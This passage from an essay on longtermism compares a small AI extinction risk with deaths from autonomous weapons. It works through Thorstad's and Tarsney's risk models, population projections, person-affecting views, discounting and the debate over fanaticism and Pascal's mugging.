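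The evidence is better for asteroids, because astronomers have already tracked most of the large ones. A NASA survey to find them had cost $71 million by 2012. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that, if there are 10¹⁴ future lives, each $100 spent on the survey saved 0.05 lives, twice as many as $100 spent on bednets. On the same assumption, finding the remaining large asteroids would save only 0.00003 lives per $100, far fewer than bednets. So even for the best-documented risk, the case for spending more now depends on the larger estimates of future population.

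### Thorstad's model

Humanity will face other dangers in every later century, but multiplying a risk by 10¹⁶ lives treats those lives as certain if humanity avoids this one catastrophe. Thorstad used a simple model, based on work by the philosopher Toby Ord, to show how much those later dangers matter.

Suppose each century of human life has the same value *v*, and the risk of extinction in each century is always *r*. If humanity survives this century, it gains *v*. It has a 1 − *r* chance of surviving the next century and gaining *v* again, a (1 − *r*)² chance of surviving the one after that as well, and so on. The value of surviving this century is therefore:

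v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v / r

The sum is a geometric series, so it equals *v*/*r*. Surviving this century is worth five centuries of human life if *r* is 20%, and a thousand if *r* is 0.1%.

Now suppose someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without changing the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*, so the value of the action is:

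fr × v / r = fv

Halving a 20% risk of extinction is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk, namely half a century of human life. Halving the higher risk lowers the chance of extinction by more, but it protects a shorter future because humanity will probably die out soon anyway. These two effects cancel out.

Eliminating a 0.001% risk means that *f* is 1, so it is worth one century of human life, or ten billion lives if ten billion people live in each century. This is about 120,000 times the expected loss of 83,000 lives among people alive today, and far more than any estimate for autonomous weapons, but only a tenth of the 100 billion lives from Bostrom's figure. No reduction in this century's risk alone can be worth more than *v*.

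### What if AI is not the only danger?

The result of one century holds only if 0.001% is the risk of extinction from all causes. If 0.001% is the risk from AI alone, other dangers shorten the future that an AI catastrophe would destroy. Removing 0.001 percentage points of risk is then worth 0.00001 × *v*/*r*, where *r* is the total risk per century.

| Total risk per century | Value of surviving this century | Expected lives saved by removing a 0.001% risk |
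|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (AI is the only danger) | 100,000 centuries | 10 billion |
| 0.1% | 1,000 centuries | 100 million |
| 1% | 100 centuries | 10 million |
| 20% | 5 centuries | 500,000 |

The middle estimate for autonomous weapons is between 74,000 and 740,000 extra deaths by 2100, and the high estimate is between 3.7 million and 15 million. At a total risk of 20% per century, which is close to several well-known estimates, a 0.001% risk from AI is within the middle range for weapons. At 1%, it is within the high range. (Measuring in years of life would roughly halve the weapons figures, because most soldiers have already lived part of theirs.)

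Pessimism about humanity's future therefore weakens the case for removing a small, fixed amount of risk. Someone who believes that pandemics, nuclear war and future technologies will probably end civilisation within a few centuries has less reason to worry about an extra 0.001% risk from AI. This is the opposite of what most people expect, and is the main point of Thorstad's paper.

Thorstad's other paper applies the same reasoning to a published estimate for pandemics. In 2017, Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated that spending $250 billion to cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1% would save a year of life for every $18 to $50, on one of their three models. They left out other dangers and assumed that the spending would also reduce biological risk in every later century. Thorstad assumes a total risk of 20% per century and a reduction that lasts only for this century,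 which raises the cost to between $35,000 and $100,000 per year of life, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

### Growing populations

Thorstad's simple model assumes that later centuries are no better than this one, but they might be better if people settle other planets or live much longer. If value grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv*/*r* instead of *fv*. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth *fv*(2 − *r*)/*r*².

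When the risk is high, growth in value makes little difference. With a 20% risk per century, a 10% cut in that risk is worth half a century of human life under steady growth and 4.5 centuries under faster growth. With a 0.02% risk, the same cut is worth 500 centuries under steady growth and about five million under faster growth. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad concludes that preventing extinction can have astronomical value if value grows quickly, but only for someone who thinks the total risk is low.

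A person who thinks the total risk from all causes is 0.001% is extremely optimistic. For them, removing that risk is worth 100,000 centuries with steady growth, so the limit of one century no longer applies. Few people can hold that view consistently, since Ord puts the natural risk from events such as asteroids and volcanoes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which is ten times as high.

### The time of perils

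Many people who worry about extinction think the danger is high now but will fall sharply if humanity gets through the next few centuries. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this period the time of perils. If the danger does fall this way, surviving this century could be worth far more than Thorstad's simple model implies.

Suppose the risk is *r* for *N* centuries and then drops permanently to a lower level *q*. Write *S* for the value of the safe future, which is *v*(1 − *q*)/*q*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth:

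fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹S

The first part is the gain during the dangerous period and is always less than *v*. The second part is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries and by the value of what follows. The table gives Thorstad's results, in centuries of human life, for a 10% cut in a 20% risk.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
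|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

(One sentence in the paper gives 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula and the paper's own table give 16.)

The value is large only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterward is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this danger for a weekend, so it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving. The other faces it for a year, so almost nothing will help, and it would be better to enjoy the time left.

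In the same model, if this century is the only dangerous one, surviving it is worth *v*/*q*. With ten billion lives per century, that equals Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives only if the later extinction risk is one in a million per century. The natural risk alone is about a hundred times that, so people would have to bring asteroids and volcanoes under control as well as their own technology. If they eliminated every man-made danger but left the natural ones, a 0.001% risk of extinction this century would mean an expected loss of about a billion lives.

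### Would the risk really fall?

One argument for a future drop in risk is that humanity will become wiser. Sagan and Ord both thought that humanity's power had grown faster than its wisdom, but that wisdom might eventually catch up. Thorstad replies that neither explains how greater wisdom would reduce the risk by so much, or why it would do so soon.

The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner gives a more precise argument, based on the idea that people should spend more on safety as they get richer. In his model, risk rises at first and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the most worrying risks come from new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, which they rarely do.

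Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but probably not from a hostile AI or an engineered disease that could reach those planets too. The main reason to think risk is high today is that people keep inventing dangerous technologies. The same reasoning suggests that risk will stay high or rise unless something changes.

Advanced AI might lower the risk, since a well-designed system could, in principle, prevent wars, detect new diseases and stop anyone from building dangerous weapons. Thorstad's 2023 paper mentions this possibility only in a footnote, and *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) limits its criticism to arguments that do not appeal to AI. In the comments on Riley Harris's summary of that paper, one reader objected that AI is the main reason most people believe in the time of perils. Another replied that the idea of an AI that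 fixes everything forever is popular in a few subcultures but unproven.

The omission matters here because AI is on one side of the comparison. Whether someone can expect AI to end the time of perils depends partly on why she puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.001%. If she thinks AI will never be powerful enough to threaten humanity, she can hardly expect it to protect humanity from everything else. But she can expect a long and secure future if she thinks AI will be extremely powerful and almost certainly safe, and the remaining 0.001% risk then puts that whole future at stake.

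Few people can be certain either way. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that the risk falls to one in a million per century after this century. That possibility alone contributes 1% × 100 billion = 1 billion expected lives, far more than the high estimate for weapons. A 0.015% chance would be enough to match that estimate. So even if Thorstad's objections make a safe future look unlikely, that future can still determine the result, unless it is a mistake to let unlikely but enormous outcomes do so.

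### How quickly does influence fade?

Another doubt about longtermism is that nobody can predict the effects of their actions over thousands of years. Philip Tetlock's research on political and economic forecasting found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast five years ahead. Greaves and MacAskill discuss how longtermists in the Middle Ages might have backed the violent spread of Christianity and overlooked the benefits of science.

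Preventing extinction is less vulnerable to this objection than most attempts to shape the future, because it doesn't require predicting what later generations will want, but its effects can still end. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes would provide about 10,000 healthy years of life. Work on preventing extinction would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by an amount *p*.

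Tarsney deliberately chooses a tiny value for *p*, the increase in humanity's chance of survival from spending $1 million. If all human labour for a thousand years could raise that chance by one percentage point, and $1 million buys two trillionths of that labour, then *p* is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Tarsney also assumes that, after the first thousand years, there is a constant yearly chance *r* that something cancels the benefit. A later catastrophe might destroy humanity anyway, or another intelligent species might have taken humanity's place if it had died out.

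If people stay on Earth and enjoy six billion healthy years of life every year, the benefit is approximately *p* × 6 billion / *r*. Setting this equal to 10,000 gives *r* = 0.0000012% per year, or about 1 in 83 million. Preventing extinction is the better choice only if cancelling events are rarer than that, and Tarsney calls this threshold extremely demanding. If people spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, the threshold is 0.0135% per year, which is much easier to meet. Thorstad argues that settlers would stop for about a thousand years to develop each new planet, which lowers the threshold to about 0.00145% per year.

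These thresholds are strict partly because *p* is so small. Removing a 0.001% risk of extinction would change humanity's chance of survival up to 500 million times as much as spending Tarsney's $1 million would. Tarsney's Earth-bound model has almost the same form as Thorstad's simple one, but uses yearly cancelling events instead of the risk per century. It therefore leads to a similar comparison with autonomous weapons.

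Tarsney then allows for uncertainty about the numbers. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that people eventually settle space and, if they do, a 1 in 1,000 chance that cancelling events happen no more than once in a million years. Preventing extinction is then at least 47 times as good as public health, but nearly all of its value depends on both conditions being true, which has a probability of one in a million. Tarsney thinks the case for longtermism survives the objection about prediction, but is uneasy that it may depend on such small probabilities.

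### How many people will actually be born?

Estimates of 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁶ future lives depend on people keeping the Earth close to full for a very long time. Most demographers expect the population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then decline. The average woman now has about 2.3 children, compared with more than five in 1965, and the average is already well below two in most rich countries.

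Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected that if fertility settled at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe. With 30 billion future lives, the expected loss from a 0.001% risk of extinction is 300,000 future lives and 83,000 present ones. The total of 383,000 is within the middle range for autonomous weapons.

Some people expect fertility to recover because groups that have many children will make up a growing share of the population, or because technology will make parenthood easier. Thorstad points out that fertility is falling quickly in those groups too, and that washing machines, disposable nappies and much shorter working hours haven't stopped the decline.

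Still, projecting birth rates over many centuries takes a lot of confidence, and the expected number of future people could be far higher than the most likely number. Greaves and MacAskill note that a 50% chance of no future people would only halve the expected number, while a 1% chance of a vast population could multiply it by 100. If there is a 1% chance of 10¹⁴ future lives and Geruso and Spears are otherwise right, a 0.001% risk of extinction has an expected loss of more than ten million lives. The demographic projection is a good reason to reject 10¹⁶ as a conservative estimate, but it can't show that the expected number is as low as 30 billion.

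A shrinking population also makes large wars more important. If only a few tens of billions of people are still to be born, a severe war or famine in the coming decades could prevent 1% to 10% as many births as extinction would, according to research that Thorstad cites. Deaths on the scale of the middle estimate for autonomous weapons would be too few to have this effect, but an accidental escalation into a world war might have it.

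### Is it a loss if people are never born?

The comparison so far counts a future life as a loss if it never begins. Many people doubt this, reasoning that a couple who decide not to have a child harm no one, because there is no child to be worse off. On such views, which philosophers call person-affecting, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but the absence of later generations is not an additional loss.

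Anyone who accepts this objection returns to the figure of 83,000 expected deaths among people alive today, however large the future population might be. The objection is therefore more decisive than the doubts about risk or birth rates, which only make the number smaller.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that, on person-affecting views, extinction may not be much worse than the deaths it involves. They reply that AI could also cause an existential catastrophe that humanity survives, such as a permanent dictatorship or rule by an AI that treats the beings under it badly. Large numbers of people or conscious machines would then exist with or without the catastrophe, which would affect how good their lives were.

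The reply works for some person-affecting views but not all. Almost any major event changes who meets whom and therefore which children are born, so the people living under a dictatorship in 2300 would be different individuals from those who would have lived in a free world. On "narrow" person-affecting views, two such populations cannot be compared. "Wide" views match people in one population with people in the other and compare their wellbeing, so the dictatorship does count as worse. Greaves and MacAskill think the narrow views are implausible for this reason. But their reply concerns dictatorship and other disasters that leave people alive, so it adds nothing to the expected loss if the 0.001% is purely a risk of extinction.

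A person who is unsure which view is right might average them. If she gives 90% credence to a person-affecting view and 10% to one that counts every future life, Bostrom's 100 billion becomes 10 billion, still a very large number. Tarsney notes that even a very small credence in counting everyone would decide most such comparisons. However, philosophers disagree about whether to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts.

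### Should future welfare count for less?

Economists usually give less weight to later benefits, partly because future people may be richer or may not exist. A separate reason is pure time preference, the view that a benefit matters less simply because it comes later.

Even a low rate of pure time preference greatly reduces the importance of the far future. At 1% a year, all the years to come are worth about as much as the next 100 would be without discounting. If ten billion people live in each century, a 0.001% risk of extinction then has an expected loss of about 100,000 lives, close to the bottom of the middle range for weapons. At 0.1% a year it is about a million. (Discounting would also reduce the harm from deaths later this century, but by a similar proportion on both sides.)

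Greaves and MacAskill admit that their argument fails with even a modest rate of pure time preference. They reject such a rate because almost all moral philosophers do. Economists are more divided. In one survey of discounting specialists, 38% agreed with a rate of zero. The strongest reason to reject a positive rate is that, at 1% a year, one death today is as bad as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now, although the people who die then will suffer no less.

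Someone who rejects the idea that later lives matter less can still discount for the risk that future people will not exist. In Thorstad's model, a constant risk of extinction reduces the weight of each later century in the same way as a discount rate. A risk of 20% per century is equivalent to a discount rate of about 0.2% a year.

### Will the future be good?

If we simply add up welfare, the future lives that extinction would prevent count as a loss only if they would contain more happiness than suffering on average. Some philosophers think they might not, because of war, oppression or the suffering of animals and digital minds.

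Doubt about whether the future will be good lowers its expected value less than one might expect. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the future is good and a 40% chance that it is equally bad. The expected value is then 20% of what it would be if the future were certain to be good, so Bostrom's 100 billion expected lives becomes 20 billion. The figure would fall to the high estimate for autonomous weapons only if the two chances differed by about 0.015 percentage points. Few people could claim to know the odds that precisely, and with odds so close, a slightly more pessimistic estimate would make the expected value negative.

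Greaves and MacAskill believe work on AI would be worthwhile even then, because it can also improve the lives of people who will exist anyway. Their reasoning is plausible for research that makes a permanent dictatorship or a cruel AI less likely. It would not apply to work that only prevented extinction, such as building shelters.

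## Does expected value commit us to every tiny chance of an enormous outcome?

Expected value does commit us to pursuing tiny chances if outcomes can be good or bad without limit, because a large enough outcome makes up for any probability above zero. Many philosophers see this as a reason to reject the method, but every alternative has serious problems too. Most of these difficulties don't arise for a 0.001% chance of losing everyone now alive, but they do for the largest estimates of the loss to future generations, because those also depend on a small chance that humanity has an enormous future.

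### From Pascal's wager to the St Petersburg game

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist. A believer who is right gains infinite happiness, and one who is wrong loses only some worldly pleasures. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite reward, is infinite, so believing has the higher expected value. The best-known reply is that there are many possible gods, including one who rewards people for not believing. Both choices then have infinite expected value, so comparing expected values gives no reason to prefer either.

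The St Petersburg game, from the eighteenth century, causes similar trouble with finite prizes. A casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. It pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The expected value is:

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This sum has no limit, so someone who maximises expected money should pay any price to play. Yet half of all players win just $2, and only about one in 500 wins more than $1,000.

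One reply is that no casino could pay the largest prizes. If the most it can pay is about $1.1 billion, the game's expected value is only $31. Daniel Bernoulli's reply was that extra money is worth less to people the more they have, but a casino could offset this by making the prizes grow faster. Tarsney (2023) credits Karl Menger in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* with showing in 1934 that, for any utility function with no upper limit, some game of this kind has infinite expected utility.

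Neither reply works well when the stakes are lives. A catastrophe can happen without anyone funding it in advance, and death is as bad for the billionth person to die as for the first.

### Pascal's mugging

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described Pascal's mugging in a 2007 blog post, and Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue in 2009. Hiller and Hasan retell and continue Bostrom's version in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023).

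An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, and promises to bring back double the next day. Pascal refuses and puts the chance that the man will keep his word at 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents of the wallet. The expected value of this offer is 20 livres, twice what Pascal would give up.

When Pascal still hesitates, the mugger claims to have magic powers and offers days of bliss instead of money. If Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that this is true, the mugger can promise 1,000 quadrillion days. Handing over the wallet then has an expected value of 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 days of bliss.

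Pascal's natural defence is that larger promises are less believable. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, he sets the probability of receiving *x* days at:

1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000))

This falls fast enough that any single promise is worth less than a millionth of a day. The mugger responds that his boss has arranged for 2ˣ equally credible colleagues to make the same promise. The number of colleagues doubles with every extra day promised, while the probability barely changes.

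| Days each person promises | Chance that each one delivers | People promising | Expected days of bliss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1.01 billion | 1,024 | 0.00001 |
| 30 | 1 in 1.03 billion | 1.1 billion | 31 |
| 50 | 1 in 1.05 billion | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 54 million |
| 100 | 1 in 1.1 billion | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.2 × 10²³ |

Pascal doubts that the colleagues are real and gives their story a probability of one in 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸). Dividing the last column by 10¹⁸ still leaves about 115,000 days in the bottom row.

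Pascal could choose a probability that falls much faster as the promised reward grows. The mugger objects that Pascal has no evidence for the new formula and has picked it only to keep his wallet. The mugger can also invent a more powerful boss and name a larger number, as long as he names his number second.

### What is fanaticism?

Fanaticism is the general principle behind these cases. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, defines it with two options:

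- **Safe:** value *v* for certain.
- **Risky:** value *V* with probability *ε*, and otherwise nothing.

Fanaticism is the view that for any finite value *v* and any probability *ε* above zero, however tiny, there is some finite value *V* large enough that a chance *ε* of *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than *v* for certain. Unlike Pascal's wager, it doesn't require infinite value.

Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, adds a version for losses, which is closer to the case of AI catastrophe. On this version, for any finite loss and any probability above zero, there is some larger finite loss such that it is better to suffer the first for certain than to run that risk of the second. Fanaticism is the claim that such trade-offs have no limit, so taking a precaution that will almost certainly prove pointless isn't fanatical in itself. In Russell's example of such a precaution,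 a woman with a slight cough misses her mother's birthday in case she gives her grandfather COVID-19.

Bostrom's work on space settlement contains an extreme example of an expected-value comparison. According to Russell, its most conservative estimate implies that cutting existential risk by one part in 10²⁴ is better than saving 100,000 lives directly. Anyone who chooses the risk reduction will almost certainly let 100,000 people die without preventing a catastrophe.

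Most people find this absurd, but Wilkinson thinks intuitions about small probabilities deserve little trust. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These findings are good reasons to doubt gut feelings about the difference between 1% and 0.001%, but weaker reasons to accept fanaticism, because someone can fully understand how small a one in 10²⁴ chance is and still refuse to sacrifice 100,000 people for it.

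### A chain of small trades

Wilkinson argues for fanaticism without assuming that people should maximise expected value. His first argument, from the philosopher Nick Beckstead, starts with saving one life for certain. A 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion lives seems better. A very slightly lower chance of saving vastly more seems better still, and so on. After enough steps, the chance of saving anyone is as small as one likes. If each option is better than the one before, the last must be better than saving one life for certain, as fanaticism claims.

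In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of trades, each multiplying the years by ten and cutting the chance of getting them by 0.1%.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
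| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 11,500 | 10¹¹⁵⁰⁰ | 0.001% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Someone who accepts all 50,000 trades will almost certainly die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking uncertain options must have at least one of three unattractive features. Under a reckless theory, any sure thing is worth giving up for a tiny chance of something enormous, which is almost the same as fanaticism. Under a timid theory, some trades that slightly lower the chance of a prize are not worth making, no matter how much larger the prize becomes. Under an intransitive theory, every step in a chain of such trades is an improvement, but the last option is not better than the first.

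Under a theory that isn't timid, some further trade is always worth making, and repeated trades can bring the chance down to any level above zero. If the theory is also transitive, the final ticket must be better than the original one, so the theory is reckless.

Most people would probably prefer to be timid, but Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity is harder to accept than it looks. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance that a machine will save 1,000 people. An engineer offers to modify the machine so that it saves 10,000 people, but with a 1% chance of failing and saving only 999. Each further modification multiplies the number saved by ten and lowers the number saved on failure by one, while the failure rate stays at 1%. After 1,000 modifications, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people, and the machine saves nobody if it fails. A timid theory might rank this no higher than the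 original 10% chance of saving 1,000, even though every modification seemed obviously worth making.

Recklessness has its own problems. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless theory must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any certain finite reward, which brings back Pascal's wager. Recklessness is also hard to avoid, because anyone who gives it even a small credence and handles moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility has to act recklessly.

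*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, argues that people can stop using the theory when it leads to paradox, as humans did without it for most of their history. Someone who did this could keep their wallet in Pascal's mugging, but they still wouldn't know how large a value has to be before the theory fails. To compare 83,000 expected deaths with a billion expected future lives, they would need to know whether either number is too large.

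### Multiplying the stakes

Wilkinson's next argument is about scale. Suppose someone who rejects fanaticism thinks that a one in a billion chance of a prize, however large, is never better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. Would that chance be better than saving one life for certain if the prize were large enough?

If she says yes, multiplying all the stakes by 1,000 changes her ranking. She would choose the gamble over saving one life for certain, but she would not choose a gamble with a prize 1,000 times as large over saving 1,000 lives for certain. Wilkinson finds this hard to justify if every life has the same value.

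If she says no, then no prize with a one-in-a-billion chance can beat even the smallest certain benefit. There must then be two probabilities between one in a billion and certainty, as close together as one likes, at which the smallest benefit with the higher probability beats the largest benefit with the lower one. Since nobody can estimate probabilities with unlimited precision, she often couldn't tell whether she was dealing with the higher probability or the lower one.

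This dilemma is less damaging than Wilkinson suggests. Someone who thinks value has an upper limit already expects rankings to change as the stakes approach that limit. But she has to explain why lives saved near the limit count for less, which leads to Wilkinson's objection about ancient Egypt.

### Does the choice depend on ancient Egypt?

The original Egyptology objection is to the view that the best world is the one with the highest average wellbeing. On that view, whether a couple should have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because the Egyptians' lives count toward the average. Most philosophers regard this as a serious problem, since nothing the couple do can affect ancient Egypt.

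Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism have a similar problem. If value has an upper limit, how much good a person can do now depends on how close past events have brought the world to that limit. Someone who rejects fanaticism could avoid this by insisting that adding the same fixed amount of value to every outcome never changes which option is best. But then their ranking can still depend on their *uncertainty* about what happened in ancient Egypt.

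To see why, compare 1,000 lives saved for certain with a 1 in 100,000 chance of an enormous number. Now include the value of everything that happened in ancient Egypt, which is the same whichever option she chooses but which she doesn't know. For any total value *u* short of the enormous prize:

- The safe option reaches *u* if Egypt contributes at least *u* − 1,000.
- The risky option reaches *u* if Egypt alone contributes at least *u*, or if the gamble succeeds.

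The safe option does better only if Egypt's value falls between *u* − 1,000 and *u*. If her uncertainty is spread widely enough, that is less likely than the gamble making the difference. For a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but makes extreme values unusually likely, a spread of at least 1,000 / 0.00001 = 100 million lives is enough.

The risky option is then at least as likely as the safe one to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some. This is called stochastic dominance, and under almost every decision theory it makes the risky option better. So a person who thought the risky option was no better must now prefer it, only because she is unsure about Egypt.

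In Wilkinson's Indology objection, a person is uncertain about the Bronze Age civilisation of the Indus Valley, and years of research could resolve her uncertainty. Until she does the research, stochastic dominance requires her to prefer the risky option, even though she knows she would judge it no better than the safe one whatever value the research revealed.

### Russell's reply

Russell shows that the general principles behind both kinds of argument conflict with fanaticism. The first principle, separability, supports a version of the Egypt argument by Beckstead and Thomas. Separability means that if one option is better than another, it remains better when the same distant events accompany both.

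Russell tests it with a St Petersburg game for lives. Lottery W creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives, depending on when a coin first lands heads. Two other lotteries use an extra coin as well:

| Extra coin | Lottery W | Lottery X | Lottery Y | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | W | 1 | 2W − 1 | 2W |
| Tails | W | 2W − 1 | 1 | 2W |

X and Y each have a half chance of creating 1 life, a quarter chance of creating 3, an eighth chance of creating 7, and so on. W has the same odds but creates one more life in each case, so it is better than either. By separability, two copies of W in different galaxies should be better than X in one and Y in the other. But the last column shows that X and Y together always create the same number of lives as two copies of W. If the number of happy lives is all that matters, separability therefore contradicts stochastic dominance.

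The Indology objection has a similar flaw. It assumes that nobody should prefer an option if she knows that she would stop preferring it whatever she learned. Fanatics break this rule too. Suppose a fanatic can play either of two St Petersburg games and prefers the second because its prizes are slightly better. Any prize she wins will be finite, and so worth less to her than the chance to play the first game. She therefore knows in advance that, whatever she wins, she will wish she had chosen the first.

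Both arguments can be repaired with narrower principles, such as separability for lotteries with a finite number of outcomes, but it is unclear why distant events should be irrelevant only in those cases. Russell doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true. His criticism greatly weakens the arguments about Egypt and the Indus Valley. It doesn't apply to the chain of small trades, which requires only transitivity and a willingness to keep trading, so that chain is now the better argument for fanaticism.

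### Can value have an upper limit?

The most common way to avoid fanaticism is to put a limit on value or utility. Beyond some point, extra lives add too little value to make up for a lower probability.

Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* considers an example of such a limit, a view on which no outcome can be better than a trillion people living long, happy lives. Extinction could then mean a loss of at most a trillion lives, so a 0.001% risk would have an expected loss of at most 10 million lives. That is far below the 100 billion based on Bostrom's population estimate, and within the high range for deaths from autonomous weapons by 2100.

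But the limit also affects how much the deaths from weapons count. If humanity survives and far more than a trillion people live happily, the world will reach the maximum value with or without a war that kills ten million, so the war would count for nothing. If value approaches the limit gradually, the effect is nearly the same, because each life adds almost nothing near the limit.

A limit on value may strengthen the case for preventing extinction. Suppose the best possible world scores 1, an extinct world scores 0.5, and any world in which humanity survives scores within 0.000000001 of the maximum. Removing a 0.001% risk of extinction adds about 0.000005 to the expected score, which is 5,000 times the most that any improvement to a surviving world could add. Whether a limit favors putting autonomous weapons first therefore depends partly on how close to that limit we expect the world to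 be.

### Ordinary long shots and outlandish ones

Hiller and Hasan think Pascal can keep his wallet without changing decision theory. Their "many muggers" reply resembles the many-gods objection. If Pascal takes seriously a magical reward for paying, he should also consider one for refusing. Another stranger from the same dimension might give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss because he kept his money. He has no reason to think this is less likely, so the two possibilities cancel out.

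They add that the request is evidence against the mugger, because someone with unlimited powers would hardly need a few livres. Yudkowsky didn't think that cancelling possibilities solved his version of the problem, but the reply at least explains what is wrong with the mugging. The mugger draws attention to one remote possibility and leaves out all the others.

The reply works only if the possibilities on each side balance. Hiller and Hasan don't apply it to the small chance that a car journey worsens climate change, because driving is more likely to make the climate worse than better. The reply also seems not to apply to an AI catastrophe if there is evidence that particular systems are dangerous. It is less clear whether it applies to speculative work on AI safety, which could backfire. Hiller and Hasan believe that at least some tiny risks to future people cancel out, but they don't defend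 that claim in the article.

Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, also distinguishes muggings from ordinary long shots. In one case, a man offers to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic. In another, a warlord promises to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week later. Kaczmarek would pay the warlord but not the magician, even if both offers had the same expected value. Snow in Los Angeles is rare but fits what people know about weather, while the magic would overturn their whole understanding of the world.

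His rule is that people may ignore outcomes that could happen only if the world works in ways they scarcely believe in. How it applies to a 0.001% risk from AI depends on why someone gives that estimate. The catastrophe is like the snow if a sceptic thinks several unlikely but ordinary failures would have to coincide, and more like the magic if she thinks it would require a theory of intelligence that she is 99.999% sure is false.

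Kaczmarek's first version of the rule ignored any outcome far enough from a person's usual picture of the world, however probable it was. That might have let someone switch on a homemade machine that would destroy the Earth if string theory were true, even if she gave string theory a 50% chance. He therefore limited the rule to theories that together receive very little credence. This makes it partly a threshold rule, and leaves open how low the threshold should be.

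### A penalty for claims of great influence

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a less arbitrary reason for Pascal to doubt large promises. If one person's choice decides the fate of *N* others, only one person in that group can have such power, so before looking at any evidence, each of them should put the chance of being that person at about 1 in *N*. The expected number of people each can affect in this way is then about *N* × 1/*N* = 1, however large *N* is, so the mugger can't raise the expected value of the offer by increasing the number of people at stake.

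But this penalty can outweigh good evidence. Suppose an engineer controls the only device that can deflect an asteroid heading for the Earth. With eight billion lives at stake, the penalty means she starts with odds of eight billion to one against having such power. Evidence from reliable instruments and many colleagues might overcome those odds. If 10¹⁶ future lives also depend on her, the odds are more than a million times worse, and she might have to conclude that she is dreaming despite the same evidence.

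For AI catastrophe, it makes more sense to apply the penalty to a whole generation. The 8.3 billion people alive today would be about one in 1.2 million of the people in a future of 10¹⁶ lives. Multiplying the 100 billion expected future lives by that fraction gives 83,000, which equals the expected deaths among people alive today. The penalty would cancel almost everything that future generations add to the comparison.

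That result is too strong to accept on this argument alone. If humanity does have a long future, some generation must live near its beginning, and everyone in that generation who applied the penalty would reach badly mistaken conclusions.

### Can uncertainty do the work of expected value?

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) uses the mathematics behind the Egypt argument to build a different decision theory, in which people are required to choose an option only if it stochastically dominates the alternatives. On its own, this rule usually doesn't settle a choice between a safe option and a gamble. But people are very unsure how much value the rest of the universe contains, partly because nobody knows how many planets have life. With enough uncertainty of this kind, many gambles with higher expected value also stochastically dominate the safe option.

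According to Wilkinson, Tarsney finds that this covers many choices where the large prize has at least a one-in-a-billion probability, and probably some where the probability is much lower. A risk of 1 in 100,000 is 10,000 times as large as one in a billion. A mugger's promise can be far less likely than one in a billion, and the theory may then leave people free to refuse.

This compromise is attractive because it supports expected-value reasoning for most real risks without requiring anyone to pay the mugger. However, it makes the right choice depend on uncertainty about distant planets, and Wilkinson's objection in the Egypt case was that such things should be irrelevant. Someone who became certain that the rest of the universe was empty might no longer be required to prevent the larger expected loss.

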